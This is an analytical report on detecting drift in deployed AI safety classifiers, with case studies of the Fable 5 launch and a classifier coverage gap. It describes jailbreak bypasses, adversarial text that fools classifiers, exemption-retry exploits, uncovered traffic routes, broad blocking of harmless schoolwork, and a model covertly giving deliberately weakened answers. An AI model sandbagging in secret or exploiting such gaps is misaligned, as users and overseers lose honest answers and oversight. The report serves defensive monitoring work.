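The type of model does not fully explain which models drifted. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also modelled deaths within 30 days of admission, and for that outcome one penalised logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest. Many of the linear probes in safety classifiers are also penalised logistic regressions, but results from hospital records are not a sound basis for predicting how fast a probe will drift on chat traffic.

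In another of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, the average predicted risk rose while the death rate fell. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Someone who monitored only the predictions would have concluded that surgery was becoming more dangerous.

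Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance drifts, not just once a year or every two years. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a system that did this for three clinical models from 2014 to 2023. The system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, at irregular intervals. Calibration stabilised in the mortality and pneumonia models, but their accuracy did not recover. The readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy.

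Recalibration is enough for what *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls level drift, in which the overall risk changes but the predictors keep their relative weights. In structural drift, the weights are out of date and the model needs rebuilding. In the study's records from Polish intensive care units, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between periods. Yet the fitted model showed only level drift, apparently because the changes partly cancelled each other out. A team that finds changes in its traffic should therefore check whether recalibration is enough before retraining the classifier.

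### The sepsis alerts of 2020

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model. According to a letter by Finlayson and colleagues, the model was raising spurious alerts because covid-19 had changed the hospital's patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A co-author of the letter chairs the hospital's clinical AI committee, which made the decision.

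Other hospitals had the same surge. Wong, Cao and colleagues found a significant jump in alerts across 24 hospitals after the pandemic began, as the University of Michigan reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals*, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Nurses at Michigan described the number of alerts as untenable, according to Michigan Medicine's account of the study.

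A count of alerts doesn't show how many were wrong. Cancelling planned operations keeps healthier people out of hospital, so the share of patients with alarming signs would probably have risen even if the model had worked as well as before. Some of the covid patients may also have had sepsis. But even without knowing how many alerts were wrong, the hospital could see that nurses could not respond to so many. Similarly, a company whose reviewers fall weeks behind can act before it knows its classifier's new error rate.

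Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report a suspicious model, and to tell those clinicians what happened to the report. For a safety classifier, the nearest equivalent is appeals from blocked users, though these can reveal only wrongful blocks.

### Monitoring with few labels

A random audit of unflagged conversations is the only one of the cheap methods that measures missed harm directly, but it is slow. In the silent run described earlier, about 2 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges were harmful. A team that reads 3,000 a week would find 0.6 harmful exchanges a week on average. If the rate tripled, the average would rise to 1.8, but the team would still find none in about one week in six. Over three months, it would expect to find roughly 8 at the original rate and 23 at the tripled rate, a difference clear enough to detect. An audit of this size can therefore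 catch a large, lasting change, but it is too slow to catch a jailbreak that spreads in a weekend.

The team should also run the classifier every day on a fixed set of labelled conversations. Since the set never changes, a different result means something in the software has changed, such as the code that shortens long documents. The test cannot detect a change in the traffic.

A team can monitor the classifier's scores by comparing the past week's distribution with one from a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions at any score. For example, if 10% of reference scores and 16% of recent scores are above 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 6 percentage points.

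Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS monitor on four classifiers and five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. In each run, the classifier received 500 harmless prompts and then 300 shifted ones. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, and 86.8% of runs counted as valid detections, meaning that the alarm came after the shift and there was no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the shift on average.

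Detection would be slower on live traffic than in these tests, where harmful prompts went from almost none of the traffic to most of it. If harmful prompts instead rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, at most 0.09% of the scores would move. The team would need about 4.6 million scores in each sample for a gap that small to be significant at the usual 5% level. Counting only the very high scores would work better, but it would still miss attacks that score low.

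The monitors also raised false alarms when traffic was varied but harmless. When Leong replaced the uniform test traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false alarm rate on one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A company should therefore use its own recent traffic as the reference, after checking that the period was normal.

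Averages over all traffic can hide a change in one kind of harm. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on online comments. One measured changes in the text as a whole, and it never raised an alert. On later comments from the same platform, its measure reached only 0.08 against a threshold of 0.30. Over the same comments, attacks on people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, enough to trigger the monitors for each. On a second dataset the overall measure reached 0.28, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed that result. The monitor for missed comments needed true labels, and the one for identity attacks needed human annotations. The study supports reporting audits by category of harm, but it doesn't show that a company can do without labels.

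A company with a small labelling budget may do best to rescore a random sample of conversations with a slower, better classifier and have people read those that only the better one flags. Leong gives a small example of why a second classifier helps. He used 22 prompts with added text that an automated attack had optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. A monitor on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3, which the attack had not targeted, scored most of them as harmful, and a monitor on its scores raised the alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The stronger model should stay frozen too, because an update to it could look like a change in the traffic. This method can't find harm that both models miss, so the random audits have to continue.

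### Control charts with a stated false alarm rate

A team that checks its figures every week will sometimes see a bad one by chance. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. With weekly checks on 12 combinations of language and product, the team should expect 31 false alarms a year. To reduce that to one a year, the team would need a false alarm rate of about 0.16% per check.

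A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit set beforehand. The simplest version looks at each week alone. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is how far this week's figure lies above its normal average, in standard deviations, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a limit $h$. With $k = 0.5$, each week that is one standard deviation above average adds 0.5 to $S_t$, so it reaches a limit of 4 after eight such weeks.

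With those settings, and if the weekly figures are independent and roughly normal, a false alarm occurs about once every 336 weeks. A chart with the same false alarm rate that used only each week's figure would take about 25 weeks on average to detect the same rise. Real traffic is more irregular than this because of holidays, product launches and single users who send thousands of prompts. The team should therefore set the limit by running the chart on past periods when the team believes nothing changed, and report how many false alarms occurred.

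In Leong's simulation, CUSUM took about 930 prompts to detect a shift that affected 4% of prompts, while the KS monitor could detect a shift only when it affected 20%. But 4% is 400 times the prevalence of 1 in 10,000 used here. In two runs of the same experiment on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to 100% in one and only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong could not explain the difference and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

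Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, applied CUSUM to the number of doubtful verdicts, a closer proxy for the error rate. To identify these verdicts, they trained small probes on a classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong, with one probe for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe". This method can reveal missed harm that doesn't appear in the block rate because the harmful exchanges were allowed through.

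The monitor was tested on ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on. Each was mixed in separately, with its share of the traffic rising steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 exchanges from the new category would have arrived. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift, or 15.6% (95% interval 9% to 25%), within the allowed 30%. A plain KS monitor on the classifier's scores also detected the shift in all 100 runs, slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 runs without drift. A company with no access to its classifier's internals would therefore lose little in detection, at least for shifts this large.

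### What a blocking classifier hides

When a classifier blocks a prompt, the main model never answers it. Reviewers can still judge the prompt, but they cannot tell whether the model would have refused anyway or what the user would have done with an answer, so the benefit of the block is harder to measure.

Blocking also drives some users away, which can lower the false positive rate even though the classifier hasn't improved. Suppose 1,000 virologists each ask one harmless question a week, and the classifier wrongly blocks the 200 whose work involves dangerous viruses. If 150 of those 200 stop using the product, only 50 of the remaining 850 are blocked, and the false positive rate for virologists falls from 20% to 6%. A company that later retrains the classifier on current traffic will also have few harmless questions about dangerous viruses to train on, and may make the problem worse.

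Exempting a small random sample of flagged conversations from blocking recovers some of the missing data. If the classifier flags 5,000 conversations a week, the company could let a random 2% through, have people read those 100 conversations, and multiply the counts by 50 to estimate the totals for all flagged conversations. However, harmful replies could then reach users. If half of the flags are right, up to 50 conversations a week would contain harm that the company knowingly allowed. Misusers could also exploit the exemption by retrying. If each attempt has a separate 2% chance of being exempted, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

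To limit this, the company can draw the lottery once a month for each group of linked accounts, so that a retry gets the same result. It should allow no exemption for weapons, and it can restrict the exemption to mild harms and to scores just above the threshold, where it learns most about whether the threshold is right.

Delayed action is safer for those subjects. The system holds back the main model's reply while a second classifier or a person checks it, then releases or deletes it. This lets the company see the reply without exposing users to it. The drawbacks are slower answers for honest users, extra computation and a store of dangerous text that needs strict protection. Holding back replies also cannot show what the user would have done next. Delaying an account ban can show this, but the account keeps working in the meantime, so it is suitable only if every reply still goes through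 the filter.

### Repairing a classifier that has drifted

Jailbreak detectors can miss more attacks as their training data ages. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained a detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period with the false positive rate held at 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

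Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to how many votes each had on a jailbreak website, so new prompts often resembled ones the detector already recognised. With only one week of human labels, self-training did slightly worse than leaving the detector alone (97.5% against 98.0% of jailbreaks detected, with 1% false positives). The detector also caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods it had never seen. Attackers in the study did not adapt to the detector. If a real attacker found a gap, self-training might reinforce the detector's mistake every week.

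To detect new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does. If a reply looks harmful, the system replaces the request in the prompt with each of ten known harmful requests in turn and runs each version on a small model. The prompt counts as a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm. The monitor caught 51% of the successful attacks from one automated method and 79% from the other. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, which is too many for blocking, but it could find examples for people to label. Because it runs separately from the product, a company could also use it on blocked prompts without giving anyone the answers.

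Xin and colleagues updated their model on 800 labelled comments, chosen mainly because the model had got them wrong or nearly wrong. On the harder dataset, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71% to 85%. But the published figures imply that the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged also rose, from 63% to about 71%, so part of the gain came from flagging more comments of both kinds. Their comparison with an update on 800 randomly chosen comments is hard to interpret. On the milder dataset, both updates were supposedly tested on the same comments, but the figures imply that half the comments were toxic in the test of the selected update and only a third in the test of the random one.

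Leong tried to avoid needing any new labels by using a method called conformal prediction. After an alarm, the classifier can answer "harmful", "harmless" or "unsure", and its answers are meant to include the right label 90% of the time. To maintain that rate on new traffic, the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the weighting failed without any warning. The model that compared old and new traffic separated them perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight. On public jailbreaks, Llama Guard's answers included the right label only about 56% of the time. Compressing the text representations to 32 numbers raised this to 89%, but Leong measured the improvement for only one kind of shift.

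Sandoval and Topcu's system labelled exchanges only after an alarm. It labelled 300, retrained the probes and tested the result on another 300. It accepted the update if, compared with levels before the drift, the share of harm caught had fallen by at most five points and the share of wrongful blocks had risen by at most five. If the update failed, the system could label more exchanges, for up to four rounds. It repaired 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels.

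A repair could pass that test without improving the probe. In 35 of the 79 repairs, the new probe caught no more harm than the old one. With 300 test labels, the standard error of the share of harm caught was 3 to 7 percentage points, about as large as the permitted loss. When several attacks were run in succession, each repair also added the latest attack to the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. Two of the five sequences ended when a new attack raised no alarm. Traffic was labelled only after an alarm, so the amount of harm that got through is unknown. A company should keep its original reference period as well as the updated one, and label a random sample even when there are no alarms.

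### When to recalibrate, retest or switch off

The response should depend on which part of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

| What has changed | What the company does | Which tests it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no longer match the observed risk, but the company wants to block the same items | Recalibrates and moves the threshold to match | A calibration check on fresh labels |
| The company wants to block more or fewer items | Freezes the new threshold | Second gate and adversarial test |
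| A new language, product or group of users | Takes no action on that group's flags for now | Second gate, for that group |
| The classifier has new weights | Treats it as a new version | First gate, second gate and adversarial test |
| The policy defines harm differently | Rewrites the claim and relabels the test data | All gates |
| Flags lead to a different action | Compares the new action with the old one | Third gate |

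If only prevalence has changed, the prevalence correction is enough to recalibrate the scores. But if the company then keeps its old threshold, the second row applies.

When a jailbreak is spreading, the company cannot wait for every test before releasing a repair. It can release a retrained version after replaying known attacks and checking a few hours of harmless traffic, then finish the remaining tests within a fixed time while the old version keeps running in the background. It should compare each update with the last version that passed every gate, not with the previous update. If each update may be up to two points worse than the one before, performance can fall 20 points over ten updates without any of them failing a test.

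The company should switch the classifier off, or at least stop acting on its flags, if audits show that wrongful blocks outweigh the harm it prevents under the agreed weighting, or if a fault stops it from receiving the full text. Michigan could switch off its sepsis model fairly safely because doctors and nurses went on looking for sepsis themselves. Nobody reads most chat traffic, so an AI company needs a replacement ready, such as the previous version, a milder action or, for the most dangerous subjects, access for vetted users only. It should practise the change in advance and name one person who can order it at any hour.

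### Approving changes in advance

US medical regulation has a procedure for software that changes often. The maker of an AI medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law enacted in December 2022 lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and changes that follow an authorised plan need no new application.

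Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on data from new hospitals. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, including the results an update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

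A plan for a safety classifier could permit weekly retraining on new jailbreaks, as long as the new version catches at least 90% of a sealed set of human-labelled attacks and wrongly flags no more than 0.2% of recent harmless traffic. It could not permit extending the classifier to a new language or changing the definition of harm. Self-training like that of Piet and colleagues would fit this plan if people label the test set.

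The arrangement would be weaker than the medical one, because no agency authorises a safety classifier or checks that the company followed its plan. An outside auditor could do part of that job. Planning is also harder, because a device maker can usually say in advance what kind of data will arrive, while an AI company cannot list attacks that nobody has invented. It can still commit to how fast it will respond and which tests the repair must pass. Publishing those commitments seems safe, but the sealed attacks should remain secret, since anyone who had them could look for variations that the classifier misses.

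## What happened to misuse classifiers deployed in 2025 and 2026

The two best-documented failures of deployed misuse classifiers are Anthropic's, largely because Anthropic publishes more about its failures than its rivals do. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 blocked a lot of harmless work, and researchers still got past them within three days. The company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on one stream of traffic for about eleven months.

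### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which outsiders use a model's outputs to train their own. A further safeguard covered requests about developing frontier AI models.

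Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be precise. It explains in the two models' system card that it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. It deliberately blocked almost every biology query.

Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran without a fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8. This was the main public figure for live traffic. It measures the share of sessions flagged, not how often the classifiers were wrong, and it averages over very different users. If 3% of sessions were about biology, and the classifiers blocked all of those and nothing else, the fallback rate would be only 3%, but biologists could not use the model at all.

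*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside report with no named author, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
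| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test is good evidence that the safeguards blocked schoolwork, but a poor estimate of how often they did. It used the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample, and covered one product at one time. Even a subject in which all 15 questions were blocked could have a true block rate of about 80%. The 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, since half of the questions were about chemistry or the life sciences. The tester expected blocks in virology, and without that subject the rate falls to 30% (32 out of 105).

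These blocks were intended, because Anthropic had chosen to block biology this broadly. The absence of blocks for computer security was also intended, since Anthropic counts security education among the benign uses its cybersecurity classifiers should allow.

### The argument over the wide margin

Anthropic's main reason for blocking so much is that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. In its post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. It also believed that the model could give a malicious user real help. In one exercise before launch, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams had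 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to measure the effect, and no group worked without the model, but the result makes the company's caution easier to understand.

A wide margin, where the classifier also blocks many harmless requests, also limits the damage from a partial failure. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier may obtain only a harmless answer.

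The remaining reason was that Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

Critics objected mostly that the safeguards blocked ordinary work. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model. The anonymous tester noted that the blocks appeared as errors in Anthropic's coding tool, and that one such error can halt a whole session of several AI agents working together.

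How much a user lost depended on what they got instead. A student whose giraffe question went to Opus 4.8 probably got an equally good answer. A virologist who needed Fable's extra ability lost the benefit of using it, and a developer who had not set up a fallback got no answer.

Critics objected most strongly to a different safeguard. When Fable 5 detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Within a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised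 and said it would make the safeguard visible.

The secrecy would also have made the classifier harder to validate. Users cannot report a wrongful flag if they do not know that the classifier has acted, so the company would have lost its easiest source of evidence about these mistakes.

### Withdrawal and return

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this method, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

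Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Before launch, US and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon finding did not contradict this, because it was a narrow bypass. Nobody had agreed beforehand whether a narrow bypass justified a recall. Anthropic argued that recalling products over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases by frontier AI companies.

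In its account of the relaunch, Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight other models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Only a separate test could show whether the same method also worked on harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

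The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures sensitivity to one known attack, so it tells us little about how well the classifier stops others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, but did not say how many more.

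The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This outside support is useful, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it, without figures, so nobody can compare the results with a pass mark.

Anthropic said it accepted more false positives to block what it regarded as routine defensive work. The new classifier may have helped more with getting the model back on the market than with preventing attacks. For the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of the blocks but allowed some searching for vulnerabilities.

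Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 overall, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the finding that led to Fable 5 going offline would probably rate 0.

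An agreed scale would have given the company and the government something definite to argue about in June. But the companies drafting the scale have a commercial interest in keeping their models available, so someone else should decide which rating justifies a recall.

### The new biology classifier

In August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with the retrained version mentioned earlier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Internal and external experts had advised on the new rules, which describe harmless uses in detail. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and coursework with far fewer interruptions.

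The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, both correct and mistaken. Switching off the old classifier for a random 85% of conversations would have produced the same figure. To show that the new classifier is better and not just more lenient, Anthropic would also need to publish how much harmful content each version misses. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

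The update mostly helped people whose questions Opus could already answer well. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. It plans to give vetted researchers access instead.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users pay for some requests that the classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge is meant to deter coordinated attacks and applies to biology, distillation and AI development, where false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Anthropic evidently measures these rates, because it uses them to decide which blocks to charge for. The page does not give the rates, so a biologist who pays for a wrongful block cannot tell how common such blocks are.

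### Eleven months without a classifier

Unlike the Fable 5 classifiers, some classifiers did not receive all the traffic they were meant to screen. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

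The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have kept out even people with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon.

Claude Sonnet 5 later flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use and no clearly concerning misuse.

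This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Their requests would have looked like part of the job. Finding nothing in 30 transcripts is consistent with up to about 35 concerning ones among the 378. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would have helped only a little, because even 3,000 harmless ones in a row would be consistent with about 133,000 harmful ones in the whole period.

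Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is more doubtful about the general argument that short exchanges are safer, because an attacker stuck on one step might need only one answer. But he agrees with Anthropic that the greater worry is that other gaps like this exist. Anthropic also raised its February assessment of its models' risk from "very low" to "low", because that assessment had not considered the human-feedback platforms.

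An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a smaller failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

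### Checking that a classifier runs everywhere it should

An accuracy test could not have revealed the gap on the human-feedback platforms, because it measures only how a classifier handles the exchanges it receives. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, but 2% of all harmful requests arrive by a route it doesn't cover. The system as a whole then catches about 93%. If misusers learn about the gap and send half of their requests through it, the system catches only 47.5%, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

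The usual monitoring would also have missed the gap. The classifiers had never run on that traffic, so there was no sudden drop in flags to trigger an alert. A company therefore needs checks that do not depend on comparisons with the past.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of routes | Use server records to find every way of reaching the model, including contractors, staff tools and test environments | Stolen or misused keys on a permitted route |
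| Matching counts | Each day, compare the exchanges the model answered with the scores the classifier recorded, separately for each route | A classifier that receives only part of the text |
| Test prompts | Send known harmful examples through every route and confirm that the system acts | Customers or accounts with special settings |
| Expiring exemptions | Give each exemption a named owner and an end date | Exemptions that the owner renews out of habit |
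| No score, no answer | Have the model withhold its reply if the classifier returns nothing | Routes where someone has switched this rule off |

Even a simple count of flags would have been enough here. The human-feedback platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. If a working classifier flags 1 exchange in 2,000, it has a less than 1% chance of flagging none in 10,000 exchanges, which the platforms produced in under an hour. Over the whole period, it would have raised about 66,000 flags. The true flag rate on this traffic is unknown, but it was probably not zero, because the contractors included red-teamers.

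Blocking and logging should have separate switches. Contractors testing a model may have good reason to work without blocks, but there is rarely a reason not to record what the classifier would have done. If the internal setting had turned off only the blocking, Anthropic would have collected eleven months of silent-run data without planning to.

Coverage is also the first thing to check when someone reports a jailbreak. Mowshowitz suspects there is a good chance that people who claim to have got around the classifiers used a route the classifiers didn't cover. If the logs contain no score for the exchange, retraining the classifier will not help.

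Anthropic has begun work on a related control. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that will stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections, and wider monitoring of how staff use such agents. These measures respond to incidents in which models misbehaved during security tests, so they may not cover contractors who chat with a model.

### Both cases gate by gate

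In the table below, "missing" means missing from Anthropic's announcements. The company may have the figures internally.

| Case and gate | Evidence published | Evidence missing | What first revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: claim and pass marks | A list of cybersecurity uses to block and to allow, published after the model's return | Target error rates, and the severity of bypass that would justify a recall | The dispute with the government in June |
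| Fable 5: development and internal validation | A statement that the August biology classifier still generally catches harmful content | Its miss rate, compared with the old version's | No specific failure reported |
| Fable 5: external validation | At least 95% of sessions without a fallback | Error rates from labelled samples of real traffic, by subject and product | Users' complaints and the 120-question test |
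| Fable 5: adversarial testing | Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak; over 99% of one technique blocked after retraining | Figures behind CAISI's verdict; the rise in false positives | Amazon's researchers |
| Fable 5: impact study | None | Any comparison of misuse or lost work with and without the classifiers | No study to reveal one |
| Fable 5: monitoring | 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the August update | Audits of conversations that the classifiers allowed | Users' complaints |
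| Human-feedback platforms: coverage | The size and cause of the gap, and a review of flagged transcripts | A labelled sample of unflagged exchanges | Anthropic's own discovery, after about eleven months |

For Fable 5, outsiders found both kinds of error within days of the launch because anyone could use the model and see when it refused. Outsiders could not do this on the human-feedback platforms, and a contractor who got an answer there had no reason to suspect that a classifier was missing.

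### What other companies have disclosed

The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers may therefore be no worse than other companies', even though nearly all the known failures are Anthropic's. Anthropic says it disclosed the gap partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault.

OpenAI has published more about its process than about its errors. *Safety checks*, its guide for developers who use GPT-5, explains that the company sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends requests it rates high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can block that person instead.

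This makes the false positive rate very important for large customers. At a rate of 0.1%, a business that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day would get 100 false flags, and one that sends 1,000 would get one. If OpenAI counts flags instead of their share of requests, the large customer is much more likely to lose access. A customer would need to know both the rule and the error rate to judge that risk. The company's system card for GPT-6 Astra also describes its layers of classifiers in some detail, but that description doesn't show how well they work in live use.

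The evidence covered so far on Google and Meta comes from outside tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama Guard 3. Those tests do not show how often the companies' products block harmless requests, or whether the companies run their classifiers on all traffic.

### The pause of November 2026

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 behind a very broad filter rather than waiting for a better one. In November, it instead paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent voluntary measures as first steps towards the industry-wide rules he wants, including compulsory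 risk assessments, testing and audits. He argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them".

The pause addresses one of the main objections to the Fable 5 launch, because users of a new model will not have to put up with a crude filter while the company refines it. But it also makes people with no interest in biology or hacking wait, which the June approach did not.

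Almost any change to a filter could count as an improvement, and the August update shows that one error rate can fall while the other goes unreported. For the pause to work as a gate, Anthropic would have to state the miss rate and false positive rate that would end it, and the traffic on which it will measure them. It should also confirm that the new filters run on every route to the model, including those its contractors use.
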